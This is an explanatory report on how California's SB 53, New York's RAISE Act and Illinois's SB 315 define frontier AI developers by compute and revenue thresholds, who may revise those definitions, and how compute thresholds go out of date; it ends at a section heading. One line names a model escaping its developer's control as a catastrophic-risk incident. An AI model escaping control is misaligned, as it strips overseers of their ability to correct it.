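# Can Small State Regulators Keep Technical Definitions of Frontier AI Up to Date?

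## Which state bodies oversee frontier AI, and what they may change

Frontier AI models are the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, which are expensive to train and used for work as different as programming and medical research. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that imposes safety and disclosure duties on companies that develop these models. All three laws identify the companies by the same two numerical thresholds, one for the computation used to train a model and one for the developer's yearly revenue. Legislators fixed both thresholds in the statutes, but models and training methods keep changing, so each state has also given a public body a role in keeping the definitions up to date. California chose its technology department, New York a new office inside its financial regulator, and Illinois its emergency management agency.

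Such a body can have two kinds of authority. The power to recommend lets it advise the legislature to change a definition, but the law stays the same until the legislature acts. The power to make rules lets it issue binding regulations within limits set by statute. California and Illinois grant only the power to recommend changes to the definitions. New York grants both powers, though it is unclear whether its rules could change the definitions.

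### The compute line and the revenue line

California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's current text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, whose registration duty begins on the same day.

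Training is when a developer runs huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. All three laws set a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, at 10^26 operations, or a hundred million billion billion. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than that to train. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

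The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model whose original run used 8 × 10^25 operations is under the threshold, but using another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model. The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes another company's model. The second company might have to add the first company's total to its own, or each might count only its own operations.

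A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. In California and New York, the definition also counts the computing power a developer "intends to use", so the duties can apply when a company begins a training run that it plans to take past the computing threshold, well before any release.

The second number is $500 million in revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above that amount in the preceding calendar year. A small laboratory inside a large corporate group is therefore judged by the whole group's revenue.

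A developer that crosses only the compute threshold has fairly light duties. It must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. At this level the report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define that as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause property damage above $1 billion. Only certain incidents count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

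Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to someone's death. They have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California and Illinois protect employees who report such dangers, but New York's Act does not.

Developers above the revenue threshold, called large frontier developers, have additional, heavier duties. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. New York and Illinois also require them to file a disclosure statement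 and pay toward the cost of administering the law, and Illinois requires yearly outside audits from 2028.

The revenue threshold also determines who faces the main civil penalties, which in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in the other two states. A smaller frontier developer that never files its incident report breaks the law but does not face these penalties.

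A large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer, so the three laws apply only to companies that exceed the compute threshold. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no obligations under any of them. It matters who may change the compute threshold because the revenue threshold cannot make up for an outdated one.

### Who may change the definitions

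California divides oversight of frontier AI between two bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal risk summaries from developers. The Department of Technology, which reviews the definitions, ordinarily approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (11 September 2025). By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must assess recent evidence and advise the Legislature on whether three definitions need changing, and in what way: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

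Under the statute, each update should aim to make "frontier model" cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" cover companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" cover the well-resourced companies among them. These definitions depend on a company's position relative to the leaders rather than on how dangerous its models are. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and left that problem to future legislation.

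In making its recommendations the department must weigh:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and it must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a company can tell, before it trains or releases a model, that the definition will cover it
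- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer.

The third and fourth factors seem to favor a numerical compute threshold over a test of what a model can do, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts.

The California Department of Technology has already collected a first round of comments on the three definitions through a web form, and said it would review only those it received before 1 June 2026. It warned contributors that it might publish every response with the author's name and told them to leave out confidential information. This makes the process open, but it also keeps out the details that developers guard most closely. The Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with other state agencies but does not have to, and the clause that permits this does not mention the internal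 risk summaries.

The department's role ends for the year once it submits its report. The law does not require the Legislature to vote or respond, and changing any of the three definitions would take an ordinary bill. The chapter on frontier developers gives rulemaking power only to the Office of Emergency Services, which may designate federal reporting requirements as an acceptable substitute for California's but cannot use that power to change who is covered.

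New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The law firm Davis Polk reports that she did so on condition that the legislature amend the act to align it more closely with California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the whole earlier article and replaced it with a new one.

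Descriptions of the Act's first version are still in circulation and can mislead. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which predates the final text, says a frontier model needed both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The current Act has neither cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* correctly reports that a $500 million revenue threshold replaced the spending test for large developers, and that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

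The new article creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. DIGIT opened registration for large frontier developers in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, it must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders, with "recommended updates to this article, if any". This instruction is wider than California's because DIGIT may propose changes to any part of the law, but weaker because it could leave the definitions out of every report and still comply.

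Unlike the other two bodies, DIGIT may also issue binding rules to carry out the new article "as needed", and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would help safety and transparency. An obvious use would be to settle questions that the definitions leave open, such as whose operations count when one company fine-tunes another's model. Replacing 10^26 with a different figure would go much further, because the figure is in the statute itself and the definitions section doesn't refer to a number that DIGIT may set. Whether the rulemaking clause allows such a change is a separate legal question.

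In Illinois the responsible body is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, it must consult the attorney general and send the General Assembly and the governor a report that includes "recommended updates to this Act, if any". As in New York, the clause covers the whole law and does not single out the definitions.

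The Illinois Act gives the agency no general power to make rules. It directs the agency to set up channels for incident reports, prescribe the form of the disclosure statement, collect fees, and name equivalent federal requirements. California and New York name those requirements by regulation, but the Illinois agency does so by posting a notice on its website. Any authority to write binding rules about frontier developers would have to come from another statute. The Illinois agency will also be the last of the three regulators to report to its state, two years after California's.

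### How California replaced rules with advice

California had considered stronger arrangements twice before it settled on a yearly report. In August 2024 both houses passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. Until the end of 2026, a newly trained model would count as a "covered model" under SB 1047 only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would count as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

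From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figures by regulation and updated them every year, so that the definition reflected technological developments and covered the models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. SB 53 as enacted instead uses a model's position at the frontier as the test. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the original statutory figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

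A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. The governor would have filled five seats, subject to Senate confirmation: one each for the open-source community, the AI industry, AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members. No member, including the one in the industry seat, could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

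Even so, SB 1047 did not let the agency change the $100 million cost test, which stayed in the statute and was adjusted only for inflation each year. Spread over 10^26 operations, $100 million comes to one dollar per 10^18 operations. Whenever cloud computing sold for less than that, a model could exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law because it cost too little to train. Lowering the compute threshold, however far, would not have brought in any newly trained model that cost less than $100 million. In practice, the agency could raise the threshold freely, but lowering it would have had limited effect.

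Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced passages of his veto message. In them, he objected to using size as the measure of danger, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also wrote that any framework for regulating AI must keep pace with the technology. He did not object in those passages to letting an agency revise thresholds, and his point about keeping pace could even support it.

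After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of academics and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on a better law. In its June 2025 report, the group urged policymakers to make sure they could update the numbers and also "change the metrics altogether". It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which starts from a default of 10^25 operations but lets the regulator consider other criteria, such as a model's measured capabilities or its number of users.

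SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, also began with a rulemaking power. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 16 July, the July 2025 text covered "large developers", initially defined as those that had trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general would have defined the term by regulation and updated the definition yearly, with the same safeguard as in SB 1047 if no regulation appeared.

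The limit on this power was more explicit. The attorney general could redefine "large developer", but the new definition could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If the attorney general concluded that poorer companies, or companies well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office was to promptly send the Legislature a proposal. Including those companies would have required a new statute.

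By September the bill no longer included the rulemaking power. The committee's second analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". These included replacing the attorney general's regulations with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropping a requirement for independent audits. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, one of the developers it would cover, supported it. The list is good evidence that the rulemaking power was dropped in a bargain with the bill's critics, but because the committee did not record which opponent wanted which change, it is weak evidence of who objected to that power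 or why.

Wiener said in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the attorney general would lose the authority to issue regulations and that the Department of Technology would instead report to the Legislature each year. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* singled this out as a notable change. The Senate accepted the amended bill on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

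The factors the department must now weigh are nearly word for word those the July text set for the attorney general. The committee also read the final wording as broad enough for the department to recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as on compute or revenue, which is close to what the Working Group had asked for. But the final Act has no equivalent of the attorney general's duty to warn the Legislature promptly about dangerous companies behind the frontier.

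The states also differ in how they fund oversight. New York charges large frontier developers pro rata shares of the full cost of administering its law. Illinois does much the same and adds any shortfall from earlier years. In both states, the definition that determines who has the heaviest duties also determines who pays the regulator. California's SB 53 charges developers no such fee.

| Body | Power over the definitions | First date | Funding |
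|---|---|---|---|
| California Department of Technology | Must recommend whether and how to update three definitions; cannot make rules on them | Report due by 1 January 2027, then yearly | No charge on developers |
| New York's DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | May recommend updates to any part of the law; may make rules to implement it | Rules from 1 January 2027; yearly reports from 1 January 2028 | Pro rata charge on large frontier developers |
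| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | May recommend updates to any part of the law; no general rulemaking power in the Act | Report due by 1 January 2029, then yearly | Pro rata fee on large frontier developers |

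## Three answers to the question

Officials and advocates give three answers to whether small state regulators can keep their definitions current. Some doubt it and want either a single federal rule or no rule at all. Others think a small office is enough, because it has few companies to watch and one definition to maintain. A third group would leave the decision to the legislature or write a definition that seldom needs changing. The positions overlap, and Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 offers some support for each.

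### Leave it to Washington

President Trump set out the case for federal control in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 11 December 2025. He writes that fifty states acting separately create fifty sets of rules, which are hardest on start-ups. He objects that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and gives Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as the example. He also argues that some state laws improperly regulate business outside the state's borders.

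The point about bias has little bearing on frontier AI laws, which deal with catastrophic risk, but the points about borders and conflicting rules apply. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a safety framework that New York requires for that model also affects customers in Texas. If Texas defined a frontier model differently, the developer would have to work out how both definitions apply to it.

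Trump asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In the meantime he directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
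- States with laws on that list would lose access to part of the money left in a federal broadband program, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws.

The First Amendment clause and the disclosure standard matter most for frontier AI, because the three state laws consist largely of duties to publish and report. But the order names none of the three, and an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Each of these measures needs a further step, such as a court ruling or an agency decision. Trump sought a general override from Congress and told two of his advisers to draft a preemption bill. The bill was not to preempt state laws on child safety, computing and data-center infrastructure, or the states'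 own use of AI. Frontier AI safety isn't among the exceptions he listed, though he left room to add others.

The White House still held this position in September 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, quotes an official's email: "The most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The official also warned that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

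The complaint in the order and the email is that there are too many rule-makers, and neither contains an argument that state regulators are incompetent. A critic who also doubts their competence can make a stronger case. To judge whether 10^26 operations is still the right figure, an official needs to know how developers train their newest models. The people with this knowledge work for the developers, at salaries a state agency is unlikely to match. An agency that cannot find out for itself has to ask the developers, who then help shape the answer.

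The RAISE Act's history gives the doubter some support. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, complained in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Lobbyists obtained changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. If the industry can sway the government of a large state in public view, it may find a small office easier to persuade.

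Members of Congress have tried several times to turn the federal view into law. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Republicans were circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, after an earlier effort had failed.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a draft AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

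On 23 July Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, followed with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Trahan cosponsored. The bill would give developers duties that grow with their size, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. These resemble the duties in the three state laws, but they would apply as one national standard. The sponsors present that standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

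A Senate draft that became public in September would override state AI laws and tighten federal control. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and a federal power to block unsafe models. These rules would be stricter than the state laws, which rely mainly on disclosure, so wanting Washington in charge doesn't always mean wanting less regulation.

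Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but saw no quick path to a law. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Until Congress acts or a court intervenes, the three states remain responsible for their own definitions.

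The patchwork of state definitions is not very serious today. California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state bills on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that five or ten more states might adopt their own definitions, and cited New York and Michigan as already diverging from California. New York has since dropped the cost tests that set it apart. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which is not law, has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

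The complaint would be stronger if the updating worked. The Illinois agency's first report is due two years after the California department's. If California's legislature acted promptly on good advice, the two states could have different definitions long before Illinois received any advice. Three competent bodies that each revise on their own evidence may well reach three different answers. The Reason Foundation proposes that states follow the same national and international standards, but federal law does not yet contain a definition for them to copy.

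The federal position also has a gap, because nobody will be revising a definition if Congress overrides state laws for three years without giving a federal body that job. Anthropic raised the practical objection in a letter supporting SB 53, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in September 2025. The company wrote that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington".

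### A small office can keep up

Governor Hochul has defended DIGIT, New York's new office, mainly by arguing that somebody has to do the job. When she signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it gave the leading technology states a "unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind, Axios reported. In September 2026 she introduced DIGIT's first full-time employee and called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", according to Spangler. Her argument explains why a state might try, but whether a small office can succeed depends more on its design.

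When Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes and Bores pointed out that developers' fees fund the office, which can enforce the law and issue rules. One argument that this is enough is that the office oversees few companies, so it may not need many people. A restaurant inspector has thousands of kitchens to visit, while DIGIT has only the developers that exceed both thresholds, and they have to register with it. Backers of federal rules accept that few companies are involved. Franklin said the FRONTIER Act would focus on only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models.

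Money should not be an obstacle either. If DIGIT cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4 percent of the Act's revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The office could grow without competing with schools and hospitals for tax money, though critics worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies that fund it.

Maintaining the definition is also a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. To say whether 10^26 still separates the leading developers from the rest, DIGIT has to know who the leaders are and roughly how much computation they used. The laws do not, however, require transparency reports to include training compute. DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could move to ask for the figure, but California's Department of Technology would depend on what companies volunteer or outsiders estimate.

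*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for revising definitions over time. Newsom commissioned the group of academics and policy experts behind it after he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares one quantity with one value and puts more scrutiny on whoever exceeds it.

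They point out that regulators in other fields often use such rules. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Under one Clean Air Act program, certain kinds of facility, such as chemical plants, need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and all others need one at 250 tons. These thresholds stand in for risks that are harder to measure. A bank with $249 billion in assets can still pose a risk, but lawmakers accept some errors near the threshold in return for a rule that people can apply.

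Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible thresholds for AI developers by what they measure:

- the company, for example its number of employees
- the cost of developing a model, including its training compute
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities
- its impact, for example how many businesses use it.

By default, they advise choosing the measure that fits the rule's purpose. They also compare thresholds by how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how easily the quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. SB 53 includes very similar tests among the factors that California's department must weigh, which suggests that the group's work influenced both the state's decision to revise its definitions and how it will revise them.

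The group's call for numbers and metrics that lawmakers can change strongly supports revising the definition regularly, but it doesn't show that a small state agency can do the revising. Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any bill. They come closest when they discuss incident reporting, where they suggest that lawmakers consider letting agencies expand the list of reportable events as evidence comes in. Letting an agency change which companies report would go further than letting it change what they report. Bommasani and colleagues add that reporting systems work well when agencies have the staff and resources to review what they receive, which is a demanding condition for a new office with one full-time employee in September 2026.

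### Let the legislature decide, or write a definition that lasts

California's legislature considered letting the attorney general redefine who is regulated under SB 53, but settled on having the Department of Technology give advice instead. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the attorney general's rulemaking power would ensure that the bill "remains responsive to technological advancements" (the committee's analysis of the earlier text). In September, after that power had been removed, the committee used the same words about the department's guidance. In its account of the change, the committee did not argue that advice would work as well as rules.

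The committee expected the definitions to need attention because training is becoming more efficient. A developer may need less computation in future to build a model capable of catastrophic harm, so compute may stop being the best stand-in for risk. The committee expected the department's consultations with academics, companies and others to make any new definitions clear to developers. It also counted the yearly advice as an advantage over the RAISE Act, whose text at the time had no comparable way to revisit its scope, though New York has since added one.

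The better argument for having the regulator only recommend changes is that the legislature should make the choice. Changing these definitions means deciding which companies have legal duties, which face the main penalties and, in New York and Illinois, which pay for the regulator. An expert can tell legislators how much computation the leading models took. Whether the law should also cover a company that is a year behind the leaders, even if that burdens a smaller business, is a political judgment, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. Limiting the regulator to recommendations also avoids the constitutional question of how much lawmaking a legislature may hand to an agency.

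California has kept a technical definition current by statute before. Bommasani and colleagues mention that the state has amended its data-breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as evidence of new threats appeared. This is an encouraging precedent, though we can infer little from the number of amendments about how long each one took or how far it lagged behind the threats.

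Leaving the decision to elected politicians has two obvious difficulties. The Reason Foundation, which generally likes SB 53 for its narrowness, expects the compute threshold to need repeated updates and is unsure that the department can persuade the legislature to make them. Elected politicians are also open to industry influence. The attorney general's rulemaking power was dropped in a bargain with SB 53's opponents, and companies have already swayed politicians in two state capitals, so the fear that they will sway a small office applies to legislatures too.

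Others in this camp want a definition that would need less revision. Their best-known text is the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (September 2024). In it, Newsom presented the central choice as whether to regulate by a threshold of cost and computation or by an evaluation of a system's actual risks. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large enough system performed them.

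Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities are heading, and he called adaptability "critical". This is an argument against fixed numbers, and also against leaving any definition unchanged for long. He did not want to wait for the federal government either, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

A definition based on actual risk would need fewer changes to its figures, because it would cover a dangerous small model as soon as someone recognized the danger. But recognizing the danger requires judging what a model can do and where people will use it, which takes more skill than counting operations. Newsom's alternative could therefore be harder for a small state body to apply than the threshold he criticized. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and attached lighter duties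 to it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a different proposal in June 2025, to regulate the large companies that develop frontier models instead of the models themselves. Its premise is that any definition based on a model's properties, such as its training compute, may soon be out of date, and that even a regulator with the power to update the definition may struggle to do so well. American regulators already take a company-based approach in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly. The revenue test in the state laws is also partly company-based, but it applies only to companies above the compute threshold.

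Company-based definitions have critics on both sides of the SB 53 debate. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size, since a small company can build a powerful model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example and quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who caution against generic company-level thresholds for the same reason. Those thresholds can also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

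The criticism of SB 1047 shows how hard it is to avoid revising a definition. In a July 2025 review of state bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported critics' warnings that the bill risked becoming obsolete unless its threshold could include other measures as the technology developed, and that it might cover routine AI development but miss smaller models with worrying abilities. SB 1047 did let an agency change the compute figure every year. The critics wanted the measure itself to be changeable, which would give a regulator more power but also be more work for a small one.

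### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement turns on questions that evidence or legal analysis can address:

1. How quickly does a threshold of 10^26 operations go out of date? If it lasts many years, an occasional bill is enough. If it drifts within a year or two, yearly advice to a slow legislature may always arrive too late.
2. Would a definition based on revenue, spending or what a model can do need less revision, and would a small body be able to apply it?
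3. May a legislature let an agency redefine who is regulated? If state constitutions forbid it, an office like DIGIT can clarify the definitions but cannot replace the number, however expert its staff.
4. How long does a revision take, by regulation and by statute? The case for giving an agency the power depends on its being faster.
5. Can small state regulators hire and keep people who understand how developers train their models?
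6. Do companies come to steer the bodies that regulate them, particularly where they also pay for them?
7. Can universities, independent evaluators or expert panels supply what a small staff lacks? Bommasani and colleagues point to the European Union's scientific panel, which can alert the regulator to a risky model that falls below the numerical threshold.

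## How a compute threshold goes out of date

A threshold of 10^26 operations can go out of date in two ways. Developers keep training larger models, so more of them exceed the threshold, and a regulator who wants to watch only the leaders will want to raise it. Developers also keep finding more efficient training methods, so a model below the threshold can match an older model trained above it, and a regulator who worries about danger will want to lower it. Whether the threshold is raised or lowered, applying it depends on a count of operations that only the developer can make exactly.

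### How to count the operations

Developers usually calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the running time, and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer trains on 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 35 percent utilization. Together the chips perform 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 8.75 × 10^18 operations a second. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 11.4 million seconds, or 132 days. At 50 percent utilization it would take 93 days.

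Another method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Two are for making a prediction and four are for working out how to correct it. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those active weights count. A model with 450 billion active weights that trains on 27 trillion tokens uses about 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 operations, a little under three-quarters of the threshold.

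The compute used for reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately, because the model first generates many attempted answers and then trains on the graded results. The state laws count reinforcement learning toward the total, though a developer could dispute whether generating the attempts is part of training.

The format of the numbers matters too. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit ones, and older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. For Nvidia's new Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs, in a reply to backslashN (2026) on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations" and specifies no format. A developer can still add up its own operations, but an outsider who learns that 25,000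 chips ran for 132 days also needs to know the format to tell whether the total was 10^26 or twice that.

### More models cross the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. The researchers estimated how much computing power will be available for AI work, assigned part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and between 103 and 306 trained with more than 10^25, the European Union's default threshold. Both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

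A threshold ten times lower would therefore cover only about twice as many models. The number of models matters to a small office because the laws require a transparency report for each new frontier model, while registration and fees apply to each company. The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, since a leading developer releases several models a year.

A threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run so far, so that it moves as models grow. By median estimates, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 models a year. A threshold at roughly a third would cover about 7, and one at a thirtieth would cover 21 or 22. These medians stay roughly stable from year to year, although the intervals around them are wide. A moving threshold would keep a regulator's workload steady, but someone would have to know the size of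 the largest run.

### The same ability takes less computation

Gains in training efficiency can let more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) estimated that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could reach a given level of ability with about a third of the operations it would have needed a year earlier.

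*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate than earlier work, with algorithms improving about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from a statistical model that puts many different tests on one scale, so that AI models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

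The gap between threefold and sixfold grows quickly when the gains compound. The table starts with an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold yearly gain | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gain | Days on the 25,000 chips above, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 132 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 |
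| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | less than 1 |

The Department of Technology's first report is due about fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. An ability that took 10^26 operations to reach on the day he signed will take about 10^25 by then at the sixfold rate, or about 2.5 × 10^25 at the threefold rate.

Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year as the year before. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the 132-day run costs about $160 million. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year and hardware kept improving 1.3-fold, a developer could train a model with the same ability for about $20 million after one year and $2.6 million after two. Many companies with far less than $500 million in revenue could afford that.

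These calculations overstate how quickly the ability spreads, because a smaller company benefits from the efficiency gains only if it knows the leaders' methods, which they often keep secret. The rate of improvement is also uncertain, because researchers estimate it from each model's training compute, and outsiders have had to guess many of those figures. If they guessed too high for recent models, efficiency has improved faster than they thought.

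The rate may also be rising, because AI systems now do part of the research that makes training more efficient. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. Progress on tasks is not the same as training efficiency, so a regulator can't simply double the sixfold figure, but the estimate gives little reason to expect a slowdown.

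### The largest runs or a level of danger

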